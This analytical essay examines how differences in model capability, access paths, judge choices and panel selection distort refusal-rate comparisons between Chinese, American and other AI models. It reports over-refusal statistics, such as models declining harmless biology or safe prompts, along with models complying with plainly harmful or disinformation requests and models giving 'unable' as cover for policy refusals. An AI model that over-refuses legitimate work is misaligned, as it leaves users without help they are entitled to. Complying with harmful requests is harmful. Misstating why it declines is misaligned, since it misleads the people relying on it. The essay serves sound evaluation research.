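# How differences in capability distort comparisons of refusal between AI models

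## What a refusal rate measures and why models are compared by it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, decline some requests. Developers train them to refuse help with violence or fraud, for example, and Chinese rules require companies to block material that might threaten national security. A model's refusal rate is the percentage of a fixed set of prompts that it declines to answer, under a stated rule for what counts as declining. Because the rate is a single number, it is easy to compare between models. News organisations, governments and academics often do so, usually to find out whether one developer or country restricts its models more than another. But the models they compare also tend to differ in capability, which itself affects refusal.

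In a typical comparison from August 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, questioned seven Chinese chatbots about ten false pro-China claims and compared their answers with those of ten Western chatbots. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, reported that the Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time and the Western ones 24 percent. They attributed the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots often declining to answer on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) gives refusal rates of 24 percent for the Chinese chatbots and 0.5 percent for the Western ones. NewsGuard scores a refusal as a failure because the user leaves without a correction. When refusals are excluded from the failures, the chatbots repeated false claims in about 29 percent of Chinese responses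 and 23.5 percent of Western ones, a much smaller difference than the overall failure rates suggest.

These percentages come from few answers. According to Antipov (2026), in *Пользуетесь DeepSeek вместо ChatGPT?*, NewsGuard put each claim to each of seven Chinese chatbots in three English wordings: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. That makes 210 prompts. However, the published percentages fit a count of only the first two wordings, or 20 answers per chatbot. MiniMax, for example, debunked 85 percent of the claims, which is 17 out of 20 but not a whole number out of 30. On that count, the Chinese chatbots refused about 34 times in 140 answers, and the Western ones once in 200.

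### What else differs between the two groups

The seven chatbots differ from the ten in more than country of origin. NewsGuard took the Western results from an earlier audit, which Lin and Blachez (2026) published in July in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. That audit tested finished products through their chatbot interfaces. One of them, Perplexity's answer engine, combines live web search with several models. Others are listed by product name without a version, and two of the listed versions, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, belong to generations that their developers had since replaced.

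Such details can change a refusal rate substantially. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that the ten leading chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined to answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024 and not at all a year later, after they had gained real-time web search. This product feature therefore changed the rate by more than the 2026 difference between the Chinese and Western groups. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* also lists the user's subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversation as factors that can alter a result. All of these are part of the access path, the whole route by which a user reaches a model, including any filters before or after it.

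Capability is how well a model performs the tasks it attempts, and it is harder to see from outside than refusal. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with agreed scoring methods. Capability is distinct from willingness, since a model may be able to explain something and still decline. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. A lower-cost model is smaller or cheaper, and the same developer often sells both. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size or version, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 family, which runs from the small Haiku to the large Opus. The set of models that a study compares is its panel.

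Suppose that in every country, frontier models refuse 10 percent of a set of prompts and lower-cost models refuse 30 percent. A study includes eight frontier models and two lower-cost ones from country A, and two frontier models and eight lower-cost ones from country B. The average refusal rate is 14 percent for country A and 26 percent for country B, even though country has no effect on refusal. Capability is a confounder here, meaning a factor that affects the outcome and is unevenly distributed across the groups, so its effect looks like an effect of country. The error can also run in the opposite direction, for instance if developers add extra safeguards that make their strongest models refuse more.

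This probably does not undo the core of NewsGuard's finding. Antipov reports that 88 percent of the Chinese refusals concerned Taiwan. Half of the ten claims in the July audit were about Taiwan, and if the August test kept that split, the Chinese chatbots refused roughly 43 percent of the Taiwan questions and 6 percent of the rest. A general lack of ability would not concentrate refusals on Taiwan this heavily, though it might do so a little. Lin and Blachez note that the international press covers local Taiwanese news thinly, which makes those questions harder for any chatbot. Chinese origin alone does not produce the behaviour, since MiniMax never refused. The audit does not show how large the gap would be between chatbots of similar capability with similar search tools.

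### How researchers arrive at the percentage

The choice of prompts determines what a refusal means. Refusing to help with a serious crime is correct, but refusing a harmless request is an error known as over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to measure this error systematically, under the name "exaggerated safety". It contains 250 safe questions that use similar words to unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds in a garden. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, changed as little as possible, to catch models that comply with everything. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person.

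The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions with its original system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's words) and 14 percent without it. GPT-4 refused 6.4 percent. A small model from the French company Mistral refused under 1 percent and would have ranked first on a test with only safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

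Within about a year, newer models could answer nearly all of the XSTest questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger and harder set, generated by machine. One language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each as several harmless ones that still sounded dangerous. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The team kept 80,000 prompts as harmless and added about 600 harmful ones as a check. They estimate that somewhat under 2 percent of the prompts labeled harmless may be harmful.

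Cui and colleagues also selected a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models in their families. This method can count against the models used for selection when they are compared with smaller ones. On the full set, the largest Llama 2 model refused slightly less often than the two smaller ones. On the hard subset it refused more often, and the researchers suspect that their selection method is the reason. The order of models within a family can therefore depend on how the prompts are chosen.

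Refusal rates also depend on sampling. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. Researchers asked models for protest flyers against various heads of state and government, five times for each leader. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers against Xi Jinping, wrote all five against Donald Trump, and wrote three of the five against Japan's then prime minister. With a single attempt, the rate for the Japanese prime minister would have been either 0 or 100 percent. Some researchers instead set the model's "temperature", the control for randomness, to zero. That makes results easier to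 reproduce but hides how close a model is to the boundary between complying and refusing.

A person or a program must then label each answer. In Röttger and colleagues' study, two people labelled every response, and they agreed in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model. The study needed a third label, partial refusal, because many answers mixed refusal with compliance. When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, for example, Llama 2 first objected to harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Such partial refusals made up 21.6 percent of its answers to safe questions. Its refusal rate on those questions is therefore 38 percent if only full refusals count and nearly 60 percent if partial refusals count too.

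The answers to 80,000 prompts are too many to read by hand, so Cui and colleagues searched the answers to their full set for stock phrases of refusal and used GPT-4 as a judge for the two smaller sets. On samples from two models, the methods differed by 1.2 and 2.4 percent, which is reassuring for those two models. Judges do disagree on harder material. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that tests 18 models, uses three judge models from three companies, which all agreed on only 69 to 74 percent of a sample of answers. Leaving out the disputed answers changed the models' final scores by at most 0.042 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper still warns of bias against models whose style is ambiguous, with long disclaimers followed by partial help.

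A cruder problem is that a label of "no answer" may cover different things. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, one of five Chinese chatbots responded to a question about the Taiwanese president's identity papers with an error message (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*). An error, an admission of ignorance and a refusal on principle all leave the user without an answer, so a rule based only on the outcome will count a model's inability as a refusal.

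### Two rates instead of one

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families on the harmful prompts and the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation between the models' refusal rates on the two sets was 0.89 (later works cite it as 0.878), where 1 would mean an identical order. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too. The Claude models of the time were among those that refused the most prompts of both kinds, while the Mistral models accepted most of both. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer of both.

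It follows that a high refusal rate on harmful prompts is weak evidence of good judgement, since a model can reach it by refusing more of everything. Youden's J, a statistic that William Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests, corrects for this. It is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does a model that refuses nothing, and a perfect model scores 1. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* supplies a pair of OpenAI models for illustration:

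- o4-mini: J = 0.96 − 0.49 = 0.47
- GPT-4.1 Mini: J = 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83

o4-mini ranked third of 17 models when scored only on refusals of harmful prompts, but sixteenth when scored by J. GPT-4.1 Mini rose from seventh to first. With 100 prompts of each kind, though, the study could reliably detect only differences in J of about 0.14 or more, so the order of models with close scores is unreliable. J also gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a service that handles dangerous material may reasonably accept many needless refusals to prevent one bad answer.

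NewsGuard's neutral and leading questions are harmless requests for information, so the 24 percent is essentially a rate of over-refusal. The third wording asks for disinformation, which a chatbot should decline to produce or correct. Antipov reports that the Chinese chatbots supplied false material in response to this wording 51 percent of the time and the Western ones 42 percent. It is hard to describe the Chinese group as more cautious, because it refused far more often when refusing was wrong and, if anything, complied more often when refusing was right.

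### Who relies on these comparisons

Companies choosing a model are one audience for refusal rates. Lin and Blachez point to businesses outside China that adopt Chinese models because they cost less. Such buyers use a refusal rate to predict how the product will behave, so it hardly matters to them whether a missing answer comes from policy, a filter or a lack of capability. In *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, tairc advises buyers to reject any evaluation that calls a model safer only because it refuses more, and to test the system in the configuration they will run.

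Governments go further and infer a foreign state's influence from a model's answers. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had inspected five Chinese models and announced that it had found biased content and security risks. Lin and Sadeghi cite a memo obtained by Reuters about the US State and Commerce Departments' quiet evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party narratives. They also cite the American AI action plan of July 2025, which calls for testing Chinese frontier models for censorship. Unlike a buyer, an official who wants to attribute refusals to Beijing needs to rule out other causes.

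Researchers who study censorship also need to rule out differences in capability, and their scoring rules can make this difficult. Euronews (2026) describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put more than 100 questions about Chinese politics to models from inside and outside China. The researchers flagged an answer as potentially censored if the chatbot declined or gave inaccurate information. A weak model gets facts wrong for reasons unrelated to censorship, but this rule counts those errors as potential censorship. The Oversight Board's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it gave every request to the same ten models. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent concerning freer ones. Differences in capability between models cannot produce that gap, since both averages include all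 ten models. They could still distort a ranking of the models, however. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, and the refusal rates alone do not show whether that reflects their developers' policies or something else about the models.

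## How the choice of models can reverse a comparison between countries

Chinese law singles out political topics, so political prompts cannot show whether a developer's country affects refusal more generally. Biology prompts are a fairer test. In May 2026, the benchmark *RefusalBench* tested 19 models from the United States, Asia and Europe on biology requests and found no sign that country predicts refusal. But its rates for individual models can show American models refusing far more or far less than Asian ones, depending on which American models are included.

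The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same protein design task, such as making a molecule that binds to a given protein, and differ only in the protein. A model that answers one version and refuses another is therefore probably reacting to the protein and not to the task or the wording. The harmless version uses an ordinary human protein. The riskiest uses a protein from an organism that regulators control or that laboratories must handle under high containment, and the third version falls between the two. The team calls the riskiest prompts "dual-use" because the same work can serve medicine or do harm.

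Each model got every prompt five times, which produced 13,389 graded answers. Three language-model judges, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, sorted the answers into full compliance, partial compliance, deflection, outright refusal and failure to respond, and each answer received the majority label. No judge graded a model from its own company. All three judges disagreed on only 2 percent of answers, almost always about the kind of refusal. The rates below come from the main table of results, which counts both outright refusals and deflections as refusals.

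The team also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts as a positive control, which any safety-trained model is expected to refuse. These prompts openly request help in making something more harmful and give no medical or defensive reason. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts, so their answers to harmless prompts are weak evidence of their judgement.

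### The country test

To compare countries, the team used only the harmless prompts, where biological risk cannot explain a refusal. They compared ten American models with six Asian ones using the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs each American model with each Asian one and counts the pairs in which the American model refuses more. The American model refused more in 33 of the 60 pairs. If country made no difference, chance would produce a count at least that high about 39 percent of the time (p = 0.393).

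This is weak evidence in either direction. To reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05, the American models would have had to refuse more in at least 46 of the 60 pairs. The team's confidence interval for the share of such pairs runs from about 30 to 78 percent. They warn that the test could miss a moderate country effect, that the panel includes only one European model, and that the American group splits into a few models that refuse a lot and several that hardly refuse. They call the result a non-detection, not a confirmed absence. But they write in the abstract that jurisdiction "does not predict refusal in this snapshot", so someone who reads only the abstract will conclude more than the test can support.

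The count depends on the scoring rule. Using the rates in the main table, the American model has the higher rate in 38 pairs, not 33, which gives a p of about 0.21. Most of the difference probably comes from DeepSeek R1. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts is 0.4 percent in the main table but 11.9 percent in the supplement, apparently because the second figure includes answers that the judges marked as non-responsive. Such answers may be off topic or cut short, so differences in ability affect a test that is meant to compare countries, although they don't change the conclusion here.

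### Why eighteen models are not twelve thousand observations

The team thinks the developer matters more than the country. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare the odds of refusal for Anthropic's four models with those for the other fourteen in the regression, holding the type of task and the level of risk constant. Odds are refusals divided by non-refusals, so a refusal rate of 50 percent means odds of 1 and a rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The odds for Anthropic's models were 21.03 times as high, a figure called the odds ratio. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt, which can distort this kind of estimate, so the team repeated the analysis without those prompts and got an odds ratio of 12.91.

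How certain is the 21.03? The team gives two 95 percent confidence intervals:

- 14.58 to 30.34, if answers to the same prompt are treated as related
- 5.70 to 77.55, if answers from the same model are treated as related

The second interval is much wider, and it is the right one to use because the regression compares Anthropic's models with others, and its 12,684 answers come from only 18 models. Another thousand prompts would describe these 18 models more precisely but would not add any models to the comparison. Similarly, measuring four Danes and fourteen Spaniards a hundred times each gives precise figures for those eighteen people but little basis for comparing Danes with Spaniards.

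A further analysis supports the same conclusion. When it allowed for both sources of variation, differences between models accounted for about three times as much variance as differences between prompts (2.70 against 0.85). The team accepts that the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty. Even that interval may be slightly too narrow, because three of the four Anthropic models are successive versions of Claude Opus. Two of these, versions 4.5 and 4.6, behaved almost like a single model, giving different outcomes on only six of 703 matched attempts.

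A developer effect can also partly reflect differences in capability. All four Anthropic models come from the upper part of the company's range, while the other fourteen include several lower-cost ones. On harmless prompts, the four refused 43.8 percent of the time on average and the fourteen about 12 percent. The gap is smaller against only GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, which are closer rivals and averaged 21.6 percent. The panel also does not show how a small Claude model would behave. In *BioTIER*, a larger biology benchmark, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41 percent of hazardous prompts, while most larger Claude models refused more than 90 percent. *RefusalBench* attributes the developer effect to Anthropic's whole access path, not to the models alone.

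The country comparison also depends on how many models each developer has in the sample. Anthropic supplies four of the eleven American models in the table of rates by country, which includes an NVIDIA model that was not in the test. When every model counts equally, the average refusal rate on harmless prompts is 22.2 percent for American models and 16.8 percent for Asian models. Averaging each developer's models first, so that every developer counts equally, lowers the American rate to 13.4 percent and raises the Asian rate to 20.1 percent, reversing the order.

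### Frontier and lower-cost American models

The American group also mixes models of unequal capability. Four are their developers' most capable models in the panel: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Another four are smaller or cheaper: GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Amazon Nova Pro and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The team did not make this split. The averages below are calculated from its published rates, with each model counted once.

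| Models | Harmless prompts refused, mean | Harmless prompts refused, median | Positive control refused, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American frontier models | 35.3% | 30.9% | 99.0% |
| Six Asian models | 16.8% | 1.5% | 51.6% |
| The Asian models without Kimi K2.6 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 41.9% |
| Four American lower-cost models | 1.2% | 0.2% | 38.7% |

A study that used the first four models to represent the United States would report that American models refuse harmless biology requests about twice as often as Asian ones. A study that used the other four, with the same prompts, judges and Asian models, would report that Asian models refuse them fourteen times as often. The Asian models fall between the two American groups by both mean and median, and they do so again in the positive control.

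The labels are rough. Two of the lower-cost models are easy to place because OpenAI and Google sell them alongside GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also in the panel. Nemotron has 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 12 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Nova Pro is the least certain case, though Amazon has sold a larger model, Nova Premier. Splitting the models by price or by scores on a common benchmark would be more reliable than splitting them by product line, but it would probably not change the result for the lower-cost group. None of its four models refused more than 4.3 percent of harmless prompts, and removing any one of them leaves the average below 2 percent.

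The frontier average is less reliable, because no model in the group is close to it. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of harmless prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused 3.8 and 3.0. Removing any one of the four gives an average between 21.6 and 46.1 percent, still above the Asian figure, but removing both Opus and GPT-5.5 gives 3.4 percent, well below it. High capability clearly does not force a model to refuse harmless requests. But the American models with high refusal rates are all near the top of their developers' ranges, so the number of such models in a panel largely determines the national average.

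These figures also don't show that American frontier models in general refuse more than Asian ones. The American frontier model refused more in 18 of the 24 possible pairings with an Asian model, but with groups this small, it would have to do so in 21 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The lower-cost American models refused more in 7 of 24 pairings, counting each tie as half.

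The team recognized the need for comparable models. It left Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, out of the country test because it had designated that model in advance as a control from outside the frontier. But it kept GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Nova Pro, and classed them all as frontier models. Adding Llama would make little difference, lowering the American average from 22.2 to 20.4 percent. Still, it is unclear why a small model from Meta would represent American practice less well than a small model from Google.

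The Asian selection is uneven as well. Alibaba's only entry is Qwen3 Next, with 80 billion parameters, although Marshall and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, with 397 billion. DeepSeek's entries are V3.2 and the older R1, while Marshall and colleagues tested the later V4 Pro. Comparing the best American models with this group would match one country's newest products against a mix of new, small and old ones from another.

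Lower-cost models rarely refuse, but they are capable of it. The team reran 36 of the prompts on five models under four alternative system prompts. Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the four. The fourth instructed it to decline anything that might help someone develop harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. Under that prompt it refused 86.7 percent of the time, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and Mistral Large 3 went from zero to 35.6 percent. Part of the difference between the tiers therefore comes from default settings, which whoever deploys the model can change.

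### One model carries the Asian average

Most of the Asian figure comes from Kimi K2.6, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It refused 91.5 percent of the harmless prompts, more than any other model in the panel. None of the other five Asian models refused more than 6 percent, and their average is 1.9 percent. That is less than one percentage point above the American lower-cost models, or about two answers per model in 235. Kimi therefore accounts for nearly all of the large gap in favour of the lower-cost American models. Without Kimi, the gap between the Asian models and the American frontier models grows from 18.5 to 33.4 points. These results are not evidence that Asian developers are cautious about biology.

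Kimi K2.6 refuses nine in ten harmless requests on one biology benchmark but almost none on another, so it is not clear that the model is overcautious. For the second benchmark, Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models 542 prompts written by specialists, ten times each. Models should not answer 398 of these prompts for general users, but should answer the other 144. Kimi K2.6 refused under 30 percent of the prompts it should not have answered and answered roughly 98 percent or more of the rest.

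Differences between the prompts may explain some of this. The harmless questions in BioTIER tend to be short and conceptual, while those in *RefusalBench* ask a model to carry out design work. A filter outside the model may also contribute. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that K3, the successor to K2.6, refused 70 percent of benign prompts through Moonshot's own service but 4 percent when another company hosted the same published model. This is only weak evidence that a filter affected K2.6, because the audit tested a different model and its two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. If a filter is responsible, the Asian average of 16.8 percent depends heavily on which company's servers handled the requests to one model.

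Similarly, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of harmless prompts on one benchmark but about 2 percent or less on the other. On the BioTIER questions, the same four American frontier models would average 6 to 8 percent refusals, mostly because of Opus 4.7. Nearly all the Chinese models refused 2 percent or less. The American frontier models still refused more on average, but a gap of a few points would hardly support a claim about national policy.

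The choice of American models also decides the order on Marshall and colleagues' hazardous prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max refused between 30 and 50 percent of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused 11 to 26 percent, and GPT-5.5 refused 67 percent when the researchers first ran it in May. The Chinese model therefore looks strict compared with the GPT-4 series but lax compared with GPT-5.5. The age of the American model is enough to reverse the result here, even without an outlier like Kimi.

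Panels also go out of date quickly. Since the May snapshot, *RefusalBench* has added Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57 percent of harmless prompts, and MiniMax M3, which refused 21 percent, up from 6 percent for its predecessor, M2.7. If both new models replace their predecessors, the American frontier average falls to 30.4 percent and the Asian average rises to 19.3 percent, which cuts the gap from 18.5 points to about 11. Two of the three judges have changed since then, so part of that shift may come from the grading.

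### Refusing often and refusing well

A country's average refusal rate also doesn't show whether its models refuse the right prompts. The team's main measure of this is Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 has the panel's highest overall refusal rate, 94.6 percent, but a J of just 0.038, because it refused 95.3 percent of the dual-use prompts and 91.5 percent of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often overall and has the best J, 0.787. It refused 81.7 percent of the dual-use prompts and only 3 percent of the harmless ones.

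J depends on which prompts are counted as deserving refusal. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so a model that answers some of them may be making a defensible choice. The team therefore also calculates J using the plainly harmful prompts of the positive control instead of the dual-use ones, and publishes this version on its public results page. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it answered most of the dual-use prompts, at least in part, but refused nearly all the plainly harmful ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064.

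The comparison between countries also depends on which version of J is used. On the first version, the American frontier models average 0.36, the lower-cost American models 0.12 and the Asian models 0.05. On the second version, in which the prompts to be refused are plainly harmful, the averages are 0.64, 0.37 and 0.35. The frontier models lead on both, but the gap between the lower-cost American models and the Asian models shrinks from 0.07 on the first version to 0.02 on the second.

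## Refusing, being unable, and failing to recognise harm

A model may leave a request unanswered because its developer trained it to refuse, or because it cannot do the task. Many studies count both as refusals. A lack of ability can also lower the refusal rate, since a model that does not recognise a dangerous request will usually try to help. The table lists the main ways a model's ability changes its measured refusal rate.

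| What happens | Effect on the measured refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The model detects that it lacks a skill or a fact, and says so | Higher |
| The model lacks the skill or fact, does not detect this, and guesses | Lower |
| The answer is empty, cut off or off topic, and the study counts it as a refusal | Higher |
| The model misses a disguised harm and helps | Lower on risky prompts |
| The model reacts to alarming words in a harmless request | Higher on harmless prompts |

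These effects can cancel out. Suppose a test has 100 risky prompts and 100 harmless ones. A model that refuses all the risky prompts and no others has an overall refusal rate of 50 percent. So does a model that misses the danger in 20 risky prompts and wrongly refuses 20 harmless ones. But Youden's J is 1 for the first model and 0.6 for the second.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals by their reasons. They collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets used to train chatbots. A "should not" refusal rests on a rule, for example about privacy, the law, sexual content or dangerous information, or on an instruction from the company that deploys the model. A "cannot" refusal rests on a limit. The model may have no means of producing an image, it may lack a skill such as difficult arithmetic, the request may make no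 sense, or information may be missing. Missing information includes events after the training data ended, facts that nobody knows, facts too obscure to appear in the training data, and things the user forgot to supply, such as the program they want fixed.

Only some of these limits depend on capability. No model can fix a program it has not seen, but models differ in skill, knowledge and access to tools. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits that stopped declining questions once they had web search had probably been declining those about recent news because they could not answer them.

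A weak model does not necessarily give more "cannot" refusals than a strong one. Von Recum and colleagues illustrate the category for missing skills with a model that declines a calculation because it knows it would get the answer wrong. A model without that self-knowledge gives a wrong answer, which counts as compliance in a tally of refusals. The paper cites earlier research in which language models tended to be overconfident when asked how certain they were.

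Some refusals are both "cannot" and "should not" refusals. If a user asks a text-only model for a pornographic image, the model has a rule against making it and is also unable to make it. The researchers concluded that no list of reasons could separate every case, so they allowed several labels for each refusal. They also had four people label 501 refusals independently. All four agreed on one category in 27 percent of cases, while in 10.2 percent they chose four or more different categories. The sample deliberately included unusual cases, and the labellers had many categories to choose from, so they probably agreed more often on the simpler question of "cannot" or "should not". But many of the refusals included no reason, so the labellers had to guess it from the request.

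A model trained not to discuss an event might reply that it has no information about it, and a label based on the wording would then put this policy refusal under "cannot". The biology benchmark *RefusalBench* has a code for answers in which a model claims to be unable to do the task, but the code applies whether or not the claim is true. Models learn to refuse from examples during training, so "I am unable to help with that" may be a learned phrase rather than an accurate report of what the model can do.

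A better test is whether the same model can do the task under other conditions. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found a clear case in GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It gave detailed and accurate answers to 32 English prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When Frank asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The English answers show that the model had the knowledge, whatever reason it gave for refusing in Chinese. The test is less useful when a model fails in both languages, because it may lack the knowledge or may be refusing in both.

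### Questions that have no answer

Declining to answer is sometimes the competent response. An older benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) but unrelated to biology, gives a model a question with one or more documents and checks whether the model declines when the documents do not support an answer. In its single-document version, the model should refuse about two thirds of the questions because it lacks reliable information. In the biology benchmark, refusing a harmless prompt is an error. A claim that a model "refuses more on RefusalBench" could therefore be criticism or praise, depending on the benchmark.

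For the single-document version, the team started with 100 questions that all the frontier models in their study had answered correctly, so later failures probably come from the team's changes rather than the difficulty of the original questions. Language models then introduced six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a demand for an opinion or prediction that the facts cannot settle. One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asks only about "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the document, so the question no longer has a single answer. Some flaws are mild enough for a competent reader to resolve, and the model should still answer those questions. It should refuse the rest and give a code for the reason.

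Claude 4 Sonnet did best on this version, giving the correct refusal code for 73.0 percent of the unanswerable questions. On a harder version with several documents, it scored 36.1 percent, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 47.4 percent. Models that rarely missed a necessary refusal tended to refuse too many answerable questions. GPT-4o missed 4.3 percent of the necessary refusals but refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered.

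The paper's abstract says that neither scale nor longer reasoning improves performance. The detailed results support this for reasoning in the one model tested: giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in which to think raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. On scale they are mixed:

- Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17 percent refusal accuracy at every size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.
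- The OLMo-2 models improved steadily, from 5.1 percent at 1 billion parameters to 19.3 percent at 32 billion.
- Meta's Llama 3.1 was about three times as accurate at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

Qwen is the clearest example of a kind of refusal that did not improve with scale. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0 percent at 4 billion parameters to 56.1 percent at 7 billion, but its refusal accuracy did not rise comparably. A general measure of capability would reflect the improvement in answering but would be a poor guide to refusal. Training methods also mattered slightly. OLMo-2 models refused more accurately, by an average of 2.8 points, after training on pairs of better and worse answers than after only imitating sample answers.

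Refusal accuracy also differs from refusal rate because it requires the model to give the correct reason. In the single-document results, models answered an average of only 5.7 percent of questions with the wrong level of detail, so they nearly always refused, as they should have. But they gave the right code only 7.6 percent of the time and usually said that information was missing. The scale results could mean that larger models refuse more often, identify the reason better, or both. These results also cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they do not show whether current frontier models still have the problem.

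### When a failed answer counts as a refusal

Off-topic, truncated and empty answers are harder to classify than stated refusals. The judges in the biology benchmark labelled them "non-responsive", and they made up only 1.3 percent of the total. The paper counts refusals in three different ways. In the methods section, the headline refusal rate includes direct refusals and non-responsive answers. The main results include direct refusals and deflections, but not non-responsive answers. According to the supplement, the main test counted all three types of answer.

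Counting non-responsive answers as refusals raises the refusal rate across the whole panel only from 30.2 to 31.5 percent. But it probably explains why DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on harmless prompts is 0.4 percent (1 of 235 answers) in the main table and 11.9 percent (28 answers) in the supplement. The supplement's rates for the four other models it lists are also slightly higher than the main table's, by 0.4 to 1.7 points, as expected if it counts non-responsive answers.

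Another finding about R1 appears to depend on the same answers. *RefusalBench* reports that R1's refusals of harmless requests fall almost entirely on prompts for bioinformatics scripts (programs for analysing biological data), with an odds ratio of 101. It describes R1 as having a different "refusal logic" from Anthropic's models. Counting 20 refusals in 25 answers to scripting prompts and 8 in 210 answers to other prompts reproduces that ratio, and the total matches the supplement's 28 refusals. Under the main table's rule, R1 refused only once, which is far too few to show a pattern. The "logic" may therefore be a tendency to produce scripts that run too long or that judges cannot classify. That would be a serious fault in a research assistant, but not evidence of DeepSeek's safety policy.

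The benchmark's test of alternative system prompts shows how a judge can report refusals that never happened. Some of the original judges were unavailable, so the team used two replacements. One of them, Palmyra X5 from the company Writer, labelled as non-responsive 58.1 percent of the answers it judged, compared with 17.3 and 10.5 percent for the other two judges. When the team read the affected answers, they found long technical text that the judge had mislabelled.

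One bad judge could still decide the result of this majority vote. When all three judges disagreed, the most restrictive label won, and "non-responsive" ranked as the most restrictive. If one judge called an answer full compliance, another called it partial compliance, and Palmyra mistakenly called it non-responsive, the answer would enter the data as a refusal.

The error was large enough to reverse a result for DeepSeek R1. With non-responsive answers included, R1 refused 93.3 percent of the time without a system prompt but 77.2 percent when the system prompt told it to refuse anything doubtful, which made the instruction seem to reduce its caution. With those answers excluded, the rates were 15.0 and 31.1 percent, so the instruction roughly doubled refusals. The team noticed the problem, changed the rule for this test and disclosed the change. They explain that R1 wrote its longest reasoning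 without a system prompt, and that Palmyra failed most often on long reasoning. This kind of scoring error mainly affects models that reason at length, so it can look like a difference in policy between them and other models.

Leaving out every non-responsive answer can undercount refusals, because an empty page returned by a filter is effectively a refusal. The benchmark's test with plainly harmful prompts therefore counts empty answers as refusals. For its dual-use prompts, the paper reports non-responsive answers in a separate column, which avoids having to either count them as refusals or leave them out. On these prompts, R1 has no refusals, 4.7 percent non-responsive answers and 36.2 percent partial compliance.

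### Hidden harms and alarming words

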